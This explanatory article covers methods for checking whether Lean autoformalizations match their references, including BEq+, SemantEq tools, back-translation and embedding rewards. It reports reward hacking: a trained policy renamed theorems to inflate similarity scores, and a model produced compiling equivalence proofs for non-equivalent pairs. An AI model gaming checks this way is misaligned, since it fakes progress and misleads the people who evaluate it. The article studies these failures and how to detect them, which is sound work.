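Li and colleagues found a case in ProofNetVerif where BEq+ accepted a trivial candidate. The reference is the theorem that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space have disjoint open sets around them. The candidate's hypothesis is that the two sets have an empty intersection, and its conclusion is only that they are disjoint, which means the same thing. To derive the reference, BEq+ tried to use the candidate to show that the sets are disjoint, but Lean took this fact from the reference's own hypotheses. A library theorem then supplied the open sets. The candidate's name appeared in the proof script but not in the finished proof.

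SemantEq instead specifies in advance how one statement may turn into another. It allows four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, for example by swapping the order of two conditions;
- rewriting with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from the library;
- changing variables, which includes passing to a special case;
- weakening, for example by adding a hypothesis or dropping part of a conclusion.

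Two statements are equivalent if a chain of these steps leads from each to the other. If a candidate writes `n % 2 = 1` for `Odd n`, one library rewrite converts each form to the other. If it adds the hypothesis that 4 divides n − 1, one weakening step leads from the reference to the candidate, but none leads back, because that hypothesis doesn't follow from n being odd. Getting from divisibility by 4 back to divisibility by 8 would require the fact that k(k + 1) is even, which the weakened version no longer contains.

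#### Results without a language model

SemantEq-Eval searches for such chains and then inspects the finished proof. It rejects a derivation if, for example, it can prove part of the goal without the other statement. On 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, it accepted 242 of the 369 equivalent pairs (65.6%) and none of the 934 non-equivalent pairs. BEq+ accepted 228 equivalent pairs and 10 non-equivalent ones.

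Those figures use labels that Li and colleagues revised. They changed 102 pairs from equivalent to non-equivalent, and 88 of these were reviewed partly because SemantEq-Eval hadn't accepted them, which inflates SemantEq-Eval's recall. With the original labels, its recall was still higher than that of BEq+, at 51.4% compared with 48.8%.

The researchers also constructed 50 difficult non-equivalent pairs using facts that are easy to prove from the library.

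| Candidate | Pairs | BEq+ accepts | SemantEq-Eval accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with an extra claim | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Different theorem about the same objects | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Unrelated true fact | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| Contradictory hypotheses | 4 | 4 | 0 |

BEq+ wrongly accepted about 1% of the non-equivalent pairs in the benchmark but 88% of these. As with LLM judges, a low average error rate can hide a pattern that nearly always works. Most of these tricks work only if BEq+'s tactics can prove the reference unaided, so the danger is greatest for easy theorems, whereas with a proof reward it is greatest for hard ones.

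The same team wrote both the program and the pairs, which makes the zeros less impressive. Li and colleagues also know of one false acceptance outside the scored set and acknowledge that some library rewrites could in principle connect unrelated theorems.

#### Checking proofs that a model wrote

Giving SemantEq-Eval nearly nine times as much computing time to search added only three pairs. Li and colleagues therefore let GPT-5.6 Sol write the derivations and used a second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, to decide which to accept.

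The model received 407 equivalent pairs of statements and 104 non-equivalent ones. When the prompt asked for any proof that compiled, the model proved both directions of the equivalence for 45 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. An equivalence test that relied only on whether the proofs compiled in Lean would have accepted all 45, but ProofAudit rejected them all. When the prompt asked the model to carry the meaning of one statement over to the other, ProofAudit accepted 330 of the equivalent pairs (81%), compared with 266 for SemantEq-Eval and 245 for BEq+.

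Separating the prover from the check largely solves the problem of equivalent true theorems, at least on these pairs. A stronger prover can find more of the faithful rewordings without making the check less strict.

### When the reference is wrong

None of these tests checks the candidate against the English source, so a candidate that repeats the reference's mistake will pass. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference statements in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet. Training a policy on such faulty references would reward it for repeating their mistakes and withhold rewards for correct translations.

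*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* includes an example where an error in the reference could lead an equivalence test to accept a false statement. The source statement says that the area ½ab of a right triangle with whole-number sides can't be a perfect square. In the reference, a and b are integers, so Lean rounds `1/2` down to 0 and the area is always 0. Since 0 is a perfect square, the reference is false for the triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, for example. The trained model wrote the same `1/2`, so an equivalence test should accept its statement, which is also false.

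References can also be correct but more general than the source. One exercise in Walter Rudin's analysis textbook is to prove that a lower bound of a nonempty set is at most any upper bound. Rudin's ordered sets are total, meaning any two elements are comparable. The reference also covers partial orders, so a candidate that follows Rudin's definition is faithful to the exercise but not equivalent to the reference.

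### Translating Lean back into English

Back-translation needs no reference. One model translates the Lean into English, and a second model compares the translation with the source. If the Lean version of the odd-number theorem had 4 in place of 8, the second model would compare "8 divides n² − 1" with "4 divides n² − 1", which is easier than comparing English with Lean.

Back-translation works only if the first model describes what the Lean means. The model translated the triangle statement as a claim about ½ab, which matches the source, but it omitted the rounding because it wrote what the formula would mean on paper. A model that sees `(p + q) - n = 0` in the fake Goldbach statement will probably also write "p + q − n = 0" without mentioning that Lean's subtraction stops at 0. A fluent translator tends to repair the mistakes that the test is meant to expose.

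Comments and names can also reveal the source to the first model, as they can to a direct judge, so a careful test would hide both.

*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* shows how much the names in a Lean statement can affect the reward. During the training of its 2-billion-parameter policy, a small text model turned the source and the back-translation into lists of numbers called embeddings. The reward was their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. The table shows four of the paper's hand-picked examples. In each, the Lean statements before and after reinforcement learning make the same claim and differ only in names, layout and header lines.

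| Source problem | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| An inequality about a/b + c/d | 0.590 | 0.988 |
| Writing k as a² + b² − c² | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| A sum of binomial coefficients | 0.311 | 0.923 |
| Compact sets of rational numbers | 0.205 | 0.832 |

In the second example, the theorem's name changed from `prove` to `prove_for_every_nonnegative_integer_k`. Before training, the translator had returned the Lean code in all four cases, but with the new names it wrote English. The scores rose because the policy had learned names that made the translator work, even though the mathematics hadn't changed.

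The first example, which scored 0.988, is also a trivial statement. The variables are natural numbers, so Lean rounds both a/b and c/d down. The hypothesis that their sum is below 1 then makes both quotients 0. The source's bound, 1/1983³, also rounds to 0, so the conclusion reduces to 1 > 0.

### Rewards based on text similarity

Over 700 held-out problems, training raised the average similarity from 0.513 to 0.669, a gain of 0.156. On PutnamBench the gain was 0.139, which the paper describes as more trustworthy because those problems are more varied. But the first and last examples in the table come from PutnamBench, so at least part of that gain also reflects names.

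Another reason for doubt is that, without a compiler in the reward, text that isn't Lean can score higher than a formal statement. A larger, 9-billion-parameter version, which had only supervised training, kept writing mathematical reasoning in English instead of Lean. It still averaged 0.585 on the held-out problems, more than the smaller model, which did write Lean, scored before reinforcement learning.

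Simon Sorg's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization* uses a reward that combines compilation with BEq or BEq+ where references exist, or with an embedding similarity that needs no paired data. The best model's compilation rate rose from 17.3% to 26.0% with one attempt and from 76.4% to 85.5% with fifty. The paper describes the gains on BEq and BEq+ as modest. Both tests reject many faithful statements, so faithfulness may have improved more than they show, but the measured gains are clearest in syntax.

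#### Small changes in wording

A similarity score can easily miss the changes that matter most in mathematics. For example, replacing 8 with 4 in "8 divides n squared minus 1 for every odd n" keeps nine of the ten words. Deleting "odd" also keeps nine, but makes the claim false. The faithful rewording "odd squares leave remainder 1 when divided by 8" shares only three words with the original, so counting shared words would rank it below both unfaithful versions.

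Errors in the order of quantifiers can be even harder to detect. "There is a c that works for every packing" and "for every packing there is a c that works" contain the same words, but the second claim is weaker. The Flyspeck statement contains this error.

BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between short word sequences, did poorly on the 200 pairs from Liu and colleagues. Even with the best threshold, 37% of the pairs it accepted were not equivalent, and it rejected three quarters of the equivalent pairs.

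Embeddings handle rewording better than word counts and take some account of word order, but nothing in their design ensures that changing one digit or quantifier lowers the score by much. The cycle-consistency paper didn't measure this by altering single conditions, but its examples show that new names can raise a score by 0.4 or more, so a missing condition could easily go unnoticed. A correct statement can also score badly. According to the paper, both models' versions of one Putnam problem about a limit are fine, yet they scored 0.130 and 0.220.

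A language model that compares the two English texts should notice a changed number more reliably than a comparison of embeddings. It can still make the usual mistakes of an LLM judge, and it can't recover anything the translator left out. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yousefzadeh and Cao that found large disagreement between such a judge and manual review on miniF2F.

### Costs and blind spots

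The times in the table are for different computers and sets of statements, so they are only a rough guide.

| Method | Needs a reference? | Cost | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq with `exact?` only | Yes | 3 minutes for 320 statements, no GPU | Errors copied from the reference |
| BEq with a prover model | Yes | 12 minutes for 320 statements, eight GPUs | The same, and weakened statements that a proof mentions but doesn't need |
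| BEq+ | Yes | About 6 seconds per pair, no GPU | The same, especially for theorems its tactics can prove |
| SemantEq-Eval | Yes | About 30 seconds per pair, no GPU | Errors copied from the reference |
| Back-translation with an LLM comparison | No | Two model calls | Rounding, redefined terms and anything else the translator smooths over |
| Back-translation with embeddings | No | One model call and a cheap comparison | The same, and changes to single numbers, conditions or quantifiers |

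Finding enough references is a bigger obstacle than computing time. At 30 seconds each, SemantEq-Eval could check the 10,300 statements from a run the size of FormaRL's in about 86 hours on one machine, or much faster on several. But Wu and colleagues had 5,800 references, while MathForm's dataset contains about 367,000 problems, and people would have to check a reference for each one.

Developers could still use a smaller set of references to monitor a policy that trains on an LLM judge's verdicts. They could set aside a few hundred problems with carefully checked references and run a two-way test on the policy's statements before and during training. SemantEq-ProofAudit reports each direction separately, so it can count the statements it finds to follow from the reference but not to imply it. The count would include some faithful statements, because the program accepted only one direction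 for 50 of the 407 equivalent pairs. But if the count rose during training while the judge's acceptance rate stayed high, that would be good evidence that the policy was learning to weaken theorems.
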